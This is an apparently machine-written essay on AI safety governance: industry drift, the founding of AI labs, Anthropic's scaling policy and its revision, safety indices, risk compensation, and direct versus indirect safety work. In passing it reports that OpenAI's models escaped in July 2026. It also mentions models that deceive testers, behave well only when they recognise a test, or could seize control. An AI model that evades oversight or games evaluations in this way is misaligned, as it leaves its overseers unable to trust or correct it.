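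The three historical cases all ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often drift leads to one. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. That makes it more plausible that AI companies are vulnerable to drift, especially since they have had little time to develop standards of their own.

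Attitudes to military work also changed gradually. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all banned military uses, then reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Executives had obvious commercial and political reasons to change their policies, so a gradual shift in attitudes may be the wrong explanation.

To resist normalization, Barkett and colleagues propose that safety teams be able to delay a release without product managers overruling them, and that every safety objection get a written answer. They also propose outside investigators who publish their findings, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does after air crashes. These measures would again require the people who want to release a model to show that it is safe.

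### How developers justify their work

Some AI researchers do the work simply because it is interesting or pays well. Others have moral reasons, and those reasons affect which arguments might change what they do.

Anthropic's leaders think it is better for careful people to build the most powerful AI than to leave it to others. Nate Soares, who thinks development should stop, describes this in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) as the belief that companies cannot stop AI development but can "race more safely than the competition". On this view, they may raise money, sell products and train ever stronger models, as long as they are more careful than their rivals. But any developer can believe it is the careful one. Soares leaves open whether building such a technology could be right in these circumstances, but argues that those who do it have an even greater duty to change them.

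In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. He thinks the company's approach is good if AI safety mainly needs competent people who care about the problem, but much less promising if the problem is harder than that.

Accelerationists think speeding up AI progress is the moral thing to do, so they favor rapid releases and oppose regulation. Guillaume Verdon founded the effective accelerationism movement, and the investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so if getting advanced AI a year earlier would prevent 1% of a year's deaths, a year's delay would lead to 600,000 deaths. But if that delay reduced the risk of human extinction by one in 10,000, it would save 800,000 of the people alive today on average.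 The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the risk is real and whether delay would reduce it.

Many American officials and some developers think the most important thing is that China does not win the AI race. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, combined this view with concern about safety in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), in which he argued that democracies should secure a lead in powerful AI. This view can justify military contracts, limits on selling advanced chips to China, and tighter security against theft. It can also justify skipping precautions that would slow a developer down.

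A smaller group wants development to stop. Its best-known members include Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the activists of PauseAI. They campaign for an international ban and refuse to help build more powerful models. Few people with this view work for a leading developer for long, because the view is hard to reconcile with the job.

Evidence that a company skipped a safety precaution should trouble an employee who joined to build AI carefully. It may have little effect on an accelerationist, who might consider the precaution a waste of time.

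### Did warnings about AI create the companies?

People who feared powerful AI helped to found three of the companies that now lead its development. This is the basis for the most serious claim that an effort to change beliefs about AI has backfired.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He and Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an early investor in the company, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped organise.

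Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI that December. Altman later credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff who wanted more emphasis on safety left and founded Anthropic.

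These people also seem to have sped up the technology. Amodei led the work at OpenAI on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of ChatGPT. According to the journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), he argued that OpenAI should make its language models larger as fast as possible but not release them immediately. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), which four of Anthropic's seven future co-founders helped write, showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. Any competitor could conclude from it that spending more money would probably produce a better model.

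Hao found that Google's leaders did not treat large language models as urgent until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and that Chinese investors also waited until then. Each new company added another team to the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, danger grows with the number of teams, even if every founder joins to make the race safer.

Defenders reply that somebody would have built these systems anyway. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and by 2021 Google had a capable chatbot. Computing power was also becoming cheaper. Without founders who worried about AI, the leading companies might have employed fewer safety researchers and taken extreme risks less seriously.

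This reply is plausible, but Google, which had no special concern about extinction, was in practice more cautious than OpenAI. It had a working chatbot and was slow to release it, partly for fear of damaging its reputation. Anthropic also finished an early version of its model Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and held it back.

There is strong evidence that the warnings helped inspire the companies, and the timing supports the claim that OpenAI accelerated the race. Whether the world is more dangerous as a result depends on what Google and others would have done with a few more years, which nobody can observe. The warnings may have backfired because readers learned from them both that AI could destroy humanity and that whoever built it first might decide the future, which gave those readers a reason to build it first. Baum's advice to avoid talking about a race with a winner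 addresses this problem.

### The campaign to stigmatise Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, challenged the moral reputation of Anthropic, the company most closely associated with building AI carefully. It declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its safety reputation to attract investors, staff and public support.

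The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and Bill McKibben, who had led the campaign for fossil-fuel divestment. Soares and PauseAI's leaders signed alongside Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the center's more specific charges that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its commitments to pause on its own, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

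Anthropic's leaders had already answered parts of this. In his September essay, Amodei wanted the leading developers to slow down together, which would avoid the problem of pausing alone. But in the meantime, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, loosening commitments speeds up development, which gives everyone a reason to loosen them further.

The lobbying charge came after a federal bill drafted by Anthropic leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said it had turned its published proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and that the draft did not include everything it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that when you circulate a bill, you are asking for what it contains. He thought passing the draft might be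 no better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

The statement did not deter investors, but Anthropic's share sale was a poor test of its effect. Institutions had ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer, according to 凤凰网's *全球史上最大IPO今晚敲钟！诺奖图灵奖得主联名反对* (2026), a Chinese news report. The statement appeared on the day the company set its price, so most of those orders must have come in before anyone could read it. Employees and potential recruits are a more important audience than investors, since many of them chose Anthropic for its reputation. In early December it was too soon to know whether the statement would make people leave the company or turn down jobs there.

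Unlike the KAIST boycott, the statement contains no specific demand that its target could meet, which weakens it as a way to change Anthropic's conduct. Its signatories would struggle to agree on a demand, because Verdon and PauseAI's leaders want opposite things. The statement also singles out Anthropic, although it acknowledges that rivals are racing too, so any loss of staff or trust could help a less careful competitor.

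When critics accuse a company of failing to live up to its safety claims, other developers might learn that it is safer to say less about danger, since a company that never claims to be careful cannot be accused of hypocrisy. But a company that can earn a reputation for safety without doing the work has less reason to do it. Critics could keep challenging undeserved reputations while giving developers less reason to stay quiet about danger if they asked every developer for the same thing, such as letting independent evaluators decide whether a model is ready for release.

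## Voluntary commitments and public ratings

It is easier to hold a company to a norm once the company has put it in writing. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. By the end of 2025 most leading American developers had a safety framework, and California had passed a law requiring one. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the most demanding promise in its original policy.

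### How one company's policy became a legal duty

Anthropic built its policy from if-then commitments. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The company described the safeguards for its next models in detail but left those for much more capable models largely undefined.

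OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, as Anthropic (2026) points out. Competition for staff may have been one reason. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always take more interest in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it. Amodei has a stake in this account because it helps justify founding Anthropic. The British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure on them.

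At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds. Others joined later. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could punish a company for breaking its promises. Companies gave up little by signing, and refusing would have made them look bad next to rivals that signed. Some may also have hoped to avoid a stricter law.

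*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve companies had kept their promise to publish a safety framework. Another six, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), had signed but not published one. Firm promises had also become rarer as more companies adopted frameworks. Most of the twelve used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development.

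Legislators then began to require publication. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and lets the state fine them up to $1 million per violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. Meta refused to sign. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that five leading developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, which suggests that the laws had some effect.

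California settled for a much weaker law after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 mostly requires developers to state their own rules and follow them, which gives them a reason to choose undemanding ones. If one developer promises an outside test before every release, another says it "may" commission one, and both skip the test, only the first has clearly broken its framework. Even then, if the test would have cost $50 million in delayed sales, the first developer saves at least $49 million by skipping it and paying a fine of at most $1 million. Fines under the EU's AI Act can be much larger, up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in sales.

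### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice and 100% if it described an exemplary version. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it combined the best commitments from across the frameworks.

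| Area | Best company | Median | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

The companies did best on stating how they decide whether to release a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this, though the final decision usually belongs to executives. Other parts of the frameworks were much weaker:

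- No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified.
- Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. A limit such as "less than a 1% chance a year of $500 million in damage" gives outsiders something to check, but most companies used words like "severe".
- The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.
- No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

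These scores measure what companies wrote, and their practice may be better or worse. A company with the median score could triple it by copying its rivals' best clauses, without running any more tests. On 16 of the criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. SaferAI staff had also helped to develop the standard, which is deliberately demanding, and the organisation had helped the Emirati company G42 to write its framework, which came third.

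Two companies weakened their frameworks while the researchers were scoring them. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Its draft had set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and in August it published a final framework without them.

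Google DeepMind removed some numerical thresholds and began allowing itself to justify a release on the grounds that it added little risk compared with competitors' models. Such a rule can let standards slip gradually. If two developers take turns releasing models, and each model is 10% riskier than the rival's latest, the tenth release will be about 2.6 times as risky as the model they started from.

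### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this promise with a set of plans for itself and a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry. It would not promise to follow the recommendations alone.

The company gave three reasons. First, its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Second, federal politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety legislation was making no progress. Third, some of the safeguards it expected to need might be impossible for one company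 to achieve alone. It cited a RAND report that found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

All three stemmed from the need for rivals to act together. Anthropic argued that if it stopped and others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

Critics thought Anthropic was abandoning its promise just as keeping it might begin to require a sacrifice. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the retreat by leading developers "moving goalposts", and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

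The timing partly supports the critics. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had said in a log of changes to the policy that it was becoming hard to rule out confidently that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It had also adjusted smaller commitments as they came due. After finishing one set of tests three days late, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would allow better tests. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a plausible reason each time, but outsiders had no way to make it keep the original terms.

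Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the policy and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2025, when it allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

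The old promise did change Anthropic's behavior when it was affordable to keep. To comply, the company built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it says it did so at reasonable cost. There is no similar evidence for the promise to pause, because Anthropic withdrew it before it was tested. An unenforced commitment may therefore get a company to adopt affordable precautions sooner, but other developers have little reason to rely on it when keeping it would mean losing a lead.

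### What the new policy still requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) requires a public report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months. At least 200 employees must receive an unredacted copy. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and an outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Anthropic also promises to keep protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as its current ones.

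Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a "highly capable" model and important information has been redacted from it. In other cases, a review is required only if the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board asks for one. A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

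Promises to delay such a model now depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly in the lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To match them, delaying if necessary |
| One competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

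None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay if it is level with a careless rival, although the company says it would strongly consider doing so. Being level with such a rival may well be the most likely situation in a close race.

In the two-developer game, the old policy amounted to being careful whatever B did, which earned A nothing if B was careless. The new policy is closer to being careful if B is. Such conditional promises can help keep both sides careful if both make them and can check each other. But Anthropic requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were four, and each independently had an 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance of meeting the condition would be only 41%.

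Anthropic now relies more on public goals that it grades itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of these goals in October, almost three months early. The goal was to build an automated system that could find ways around Anthropic's biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty programme combined. This is some evidence that a non-binding target can focus a company's work. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and meeting it did not require giving up a product.

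### How the two main indices score companies

Ratings are meant to make companies compete on safety by showing outsiders how they compare. For the Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and existential safety. They worked from public documents and a survey of the companies, and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute then averaged their letter grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

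In the first edition (2024), Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower. The next table compares the latest two editions. The earlier scores are from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
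| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 (F) |

The average for the eight companies graded in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Small changes mean little, because the indicators changed and the grades are matters of judgment. OpenAI, for example, lost its C+ over a difference of 0.03. The institute also campaigns for tighter control of AI, so companies may find its criticism easy to dismiss. But the falls at xAI and DeepSeek are too large to ignore, and no company scored above a D+ for existential safety in July.

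Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) helps produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures what companies disclose about their models. It scores each company on 100 indicators, such as whether it reveals how much computing power it used for training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

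The rise in 2024 happened largely because the researchers changed their method and asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public. On average, each company revealed something new on about 16 indicators. Some of these disclosures were easy to make, such as several companies' clarification that they had not used human labour to create training data.

The fall in 2025 partly reflects stricter indicators, but some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit reports, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

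Five major developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues infer that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, scored 95, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

### Did ratings change what companies do?

There is better evidence that ratings changed what companies disclose than that they changed what companies do. Companies gave Stanford new information in 2024. Five leading companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in 2025 (Cumming 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Meta received a higher grade in July 2026 after publishing a more detailed framework, which may or may not reflect more careful work.

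While the institute was grading them, however, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. They might have retreated further without the ratings, but nobody can test this by comparing them with similar ungraded companies.

Ratings may have more influence through legislators, because a company can ignore a low score on an indicator but not a law that makes the indicator a requirement. Wan and colleagues say that the first transparency index contributed to the AI Act's disclosure rules for general-purpose models.

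### Telling costly commitments from cheap ones

Ratings based mainly on documents reward companies that write well, which makes safetywashing possible: the presentation of ordinary or cosmetic activity as a contribution to safety. Some measurements also allow it. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks rise simply because models become more capable, so a company could present gains in capability as gains in safety.

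A promise is credible when breaking it would cost the company more than keeping it. Suppose keeping a promise would delay a model by two months and cost $500 million. If outsiders had a 30% chance of discovering a breach, and discovery would cost the company $200 million in lost staff and customers, breaking the promise would cost $60 million on average. At the same odds, a company that cared only about profit would keep its word only if discovery would cost it more than about $1.7 billion. Outside evaluators can raise the chance of discovery, and laws can raise the penalty.

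Outsiders also learn little about a developer from a promise that is easy to make. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and that every careful developer and nine in ten careless ones publish a framework. Seeing a framework then raises the chance that a developer is careful from 50% to only 53%. If half of the careful developers but only one in 20 careless ones would hold back a finished model to fix a safety problem, seeing a developer do so raises the chance from 50% to 91%.

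On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed the general release of a model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and Amodei said the wait could be longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This was a greater sacrifice than publishing another document, since rivals could use the time to catch up. But it may have been a smaller sacrifice than it looked, because the company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). A careless company might also accept a short delay if investors rewarded it. The announcement came 12 days after the public statement calling Anthropic unsafe, but the timing alone does not show that critics caused the delay.

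In the same week that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it refused to drop its limits on military use and lost the Pentagon's business. Those limits were specific, and everyone would have known if Anthropic had given way. Whether a company keeps a promise may therefore depend more on what breaking it would do to its staff and reputation at that moment than on how solemnly the company made it.

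Pledges that are easy to make can still be useful, because other people can hold a company to them. Employees can report a breach of a written policy more easily than a decision that just seems unwise. Journalists and researchers could criticise xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a report on its test results because it had promised to share them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety testing. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, which was hard to disprove because the pledge was vague. In California, a company can now be fined for failing to follow its own published safety policy.

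However, the more often people use a company's statements against it, the more reason its lawyers have to make those statements vague. SB 53 makes it slightly harder to weaken a framework by requiring developers to publish their reasons for any material change. A stronger remedy would be a law that sets minimum contents for frameworks, as the EU code does for its signatories, so that a developer could not escape a penalty by promising less.

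## The case for and against putting indirect work first

The simplest reason to put indirect work first is its reach, since a law binds every developer in a country while a safety team usually works on one company's models. Suppose five developers each have a model that is expected to cause $10 million of harm. A direct project with a 50% chance of preventing the harm from one model is worth $5 million. A campaign with a 20% chance of winning a law that prevents the harm from all five is worth $10 million.

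But published research can reach every developer too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, came partly from safety researchers and is now standard across the industry. It spread without a law requiring it because it also made models more useful, which a precaution that only delays a release does not do.

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (2026) argues that research on such precautions could even do harm without laws to back it. ("P(doom)" is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Cautious developers would adopt the new precautions, slow down and fall behind reckless ones that ignored them. Suppose two developers each train a new generation of models every six months, and one of them adds a month of tests to each generation. After three years, the developer that skips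 the tests has finished six generations and the other has finished five. If better models attract investors and help to build the next ones, the gap will keep growing.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that caution slows a company down. The article allows that tests might become cheap, that business customers might prefer the safer company, and that a reckless developer might lose more time to accidents. Anthropic earned the best grade in the latest *AI Safety Index* and was leading the race in September 2026. The article also treats research as valuable when laws make everyone use it, so it supports doing more advocacy but not less research.

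### Institutions that outlast their founders

Political interest in AI safety comes and goes. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, contrasts Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit with its successor, the AI Action Summit, held in Paris in early 2025. There the American vice president, JD Vance, said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety."

An institution can keep work going through such a slump. Britain's AI Safety Institute survived a change of government in 2024, although ministers later renamed it the AI Security Institute. President Biden's executive order on AI safety lasted only until his successor took office. Whittlestone suggests that one reason for the difference is that a government body that monitors AI also helps ministers who care mainly about national security or economic growth.

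Suppose an institute prevents $10 million of harm each year it exists. If it has a 10% chance of closing at the end of each year, it will last ten years on average and prevent $100 million of harm. If the chance is 50%, it will last two years on average and prevent $20 million. Making an institution harder to abolish can therefore be worth more than making it somewhat better at its job.

Research lasts too, and a new government cannot repeal a published method. Durability is also a drawback if the institution is bad. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, an overview of the field, warns that a harmful policy can constrain later ones. For example, a legal threshold for the computing power used to train a model might outlast its usefulness.

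### Work that companies would have paid for anyway

A model that leaks customers' data hurts its developer's brand and invites lawsuits, so even a developer that cares only about profit will do some safety work. It will keep spending until another dollar on safety would earn no more than another dollar on making its models more capable. One argument for funding advocacy, made in 2026 after OpenAI's models escaped, starts from this balance between safety and capability spending.

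Suppose a developer would spend $100 million a year on tests for faults that upset customers, and a charity offers it another $20 million worth of the same tests free. At $120 million, further testing earns the developer less than further work on capabilities, so it cuts its own testing budget to $80 million and spends the other $20 million on more capable models. The total amount of testing stays the same, and the race between developers speeds up slightly. If a new law instead made faults more costly, the developer might choose to spend $150 million on testing without any money from the charity.

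Economists call this replacement crowding out. It is a good reason for donors not to fund work that a developer would probably do within a few months anyway, but a much weaker objection to funding work with little commercial value, such as research into whether a future model could deceive everyone who tests it. Who does the work also matters, because a tester who fears a catastrophe may keep looking for faults longer than one who is following a checklist. Developers also have a limited number of good safety researchers, so a team that receives free tests might turn to another danger instead of shrinking.

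If campaigners spend more on advocacy, companies can spend more on lobbying, which could offset the effect. Leading the Future, for example, presented itself as a response to pressure for regulation. Supporters of advocacy reply that companies at least have to pay for this lobbying, and that their money persuades fewer people because the public distrusts them. The second point is plausible for voters but less so for legislators, who may fear a well-funded opponent even if they don't believe its advertisements.

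### Safety effort as a thermostat

Another equilibrium in the same 2026 argument works like a thermostat. A visible incident makes companies, governments and the public more aware of the danger, so they put more effort into safety. Incidents then become rarer, awareness fades, and effort falls until another incident occurs. On this account, OpenAI's models escaped in July because the company's safety effort had not kept up with their growing capabilities.

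A thermostat like this responds to the danger people can see. It could settle at a level that looks adequate but isn't, for example if models behave well only because they can recognise a test. It also fails once a model is capable enough to seize control, because nobody would get another chance to respond.

The most contested conclusion is that preventing a small incident achieves little in the long run if safety effort always returns to the level that recent incidents seem to justify. Prevention might even do harm by delaying the shock that would have led to a treaty or a strict law.

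Suppose a serious but containable incident would do $500 million of damage and raise the chance of a strong law by two percentage points. If the law would prevent $10 billion of harm, the incident has a political benefit of $200 million, so preventing it is clearly right. If the law would prevent $50 billion, the benefit is $1 billion, and preventing the incident looks like a mistake. But nobody can estimate with any confidence how much an incident would change the chance of a law, and its victims would suffer whether or not a law followed.

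### Do incidents lead to good laws?

In AI policy, a "warning shot" is an incident that alarms society without destroying it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists what would have to be true of such an incident and the response to it. The incident must come early enough, happen suddenly, surprise people and make a strong impression. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further development, and somebody must have a workable policy ready.

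Some terrible events fail these tests. COVID-19 caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have since done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment or clean the air in buildings. If criminals used AI to create a pandemic, investigators might never be able to prove it, and the public might demand more AI to speed up the search for a vaccine. After a cyberattack, companies could also argue that defenders need better models.

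*Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any disaster people survive would probably involve a fairly weak AI system, so it might not lead to measures against superintelligence. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, calls the hope of easy support after a disaster a fantasy. In her view, people will treat a disaster as a warning only if somebody has prepared them to do so.

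*Warning shots*, a 2026 article in the newsletter The Real AI, calls it "grim" that people hope for a disaster, and argues that governments can act without one. For instance, they grasped the danger of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. But *Preparing for a warning shot* suggests that some kinds of regulation may become open to discussion only after a concrete incident.

The July 2026 incident gave politicians an example to cite but had led to no federal law by early December. This is weak evidence for letting incidents happen, and better evidence for having bills and advocates ready in case prevention fails.

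### When safety work makes developers bolder

Direct work can also undo some of its own benefit by encouraging people to take more risks, a response economists call risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, largely cancelling the improvement. Many later studies found little or no such effect.

*Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) applies the idea to a single AI developer. Outsiders first do some amount, S, of safety work. The developer then chooses the capability, C, of the system it deploys. The world avoids a catastrophe with probability e^(−C/S), which falls as capability increases and rises with more safety work. The developer values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k, where k is the value of life without the new system.

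The developer's best choice is C = S − k, or no deployment if S is less than k. The table shows the results for k = 1. In the last two columns, the developer cannot choose a capability above 1.

| Safety work | Capability chosen | Chance of survival | Capability with a limit of 1 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1 | 78% |
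| 10 | 9 | 41% | 1 | 90% |

Without a limit, more safety work makes everyone less safe, because the developer deploys systems that it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. If there is a limit, the first improvements may lead the developer to deploy a system, but later ones make that system safer. Early improvements to aircraft similarly led to more crashes by making flight popular, since hardly anybody would have flown regularly in the Wright brothers' first machines. Later improvements made each flight much safer.

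Trammell expects compensation to be only partial in most real cases, partly because developers take time to respond. A commenter on his post points out that compensation also requires a developer that is holding back out of fear. A developer that already releases everything as soon as it can cannot become less cautious, so safety work simply helps. Most developers today seem closer to this case, although Anthropic's six-week delay in November shows some restraint. Competition may make compensation worse. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces a tool for exploring such models, predicts that companies will accept more risk to beat their rivals.

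The limit in the table could be technical or legal. Trammell suggests campaigning for a cap on capabilities as one way to avoid compensation. Direct and indirect work would then depend on each other, because the cap would stop the developer from offsetting safety gains with greater capabilities, and the safety work would reduce the remaining danger under the cap.

### Five steps or five routes

Most indirect projects need several things to go right. Suppose a group publishes a study of dangerous AI models. A newspaper has to report it, voters have to care, a legislator has to propose a bill, the bill has to pass, and developers have to follow its intent as well as its wording. If each step has a 60% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all five succeed is 8%. Raising one step to 90% increases the overall chance to only 12%. Removing two steps, perhaps by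 taking the study straight to the legislator, increases it to 22%.

Suppose the study could influence developers through five independent routes, by persuading an insurer, a large customer, a regulator, a group of employees or a rival company. If each route has only a 10% chance of working, there is a 41% chance that at least one does. EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* distinguishes the number of steps in a chain from the number of paths to the goal. Critics of indirect work tend to focus on the first and supporters on the second.

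The 41% figure assumes that the routes are independent, which they may not be. Suppose all five need a favourable political climate, which has a one-in-five chance of occurring, and each then has a 50% chance of working. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 19%. If every route needs its own campaign, pursuing all five also costs five times as much as pursuing one.

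Indirect work can also backfire, as warnings about AI may have done when they helped inspire the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. Suppose success would prevent $100 million of harm and a backfire would cause the same amount. Ignoring backfire, the chain of five steps has an expected benefit of about $8 million. A 10% chance of backfire reduces the expected value to about −$2 million, making the project worse than doing nothing.

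Adding routes doesn't remove this problem, because each one is another chance to do harm. If each of the five independent routes has a 5% chance of backfiring, the chance that at least one does is 23%. If several successes count as one, and several backfires also count as one, the expected value is about $18 million. But if a backfire would do $200 million of harm, the expected value falls to −$4 million, even though each route is twice as likely to work as to backfire.

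Direct work can also backfire. Training on human feedback, for example, made chatbots more reliable and therefore easier to sell. But engineers can often test a safeguard on a small scale before anyone relies on it, whereas a campaign that turns one political party against AI safety is hard to reverse.

### Slow feedback and missing solutions

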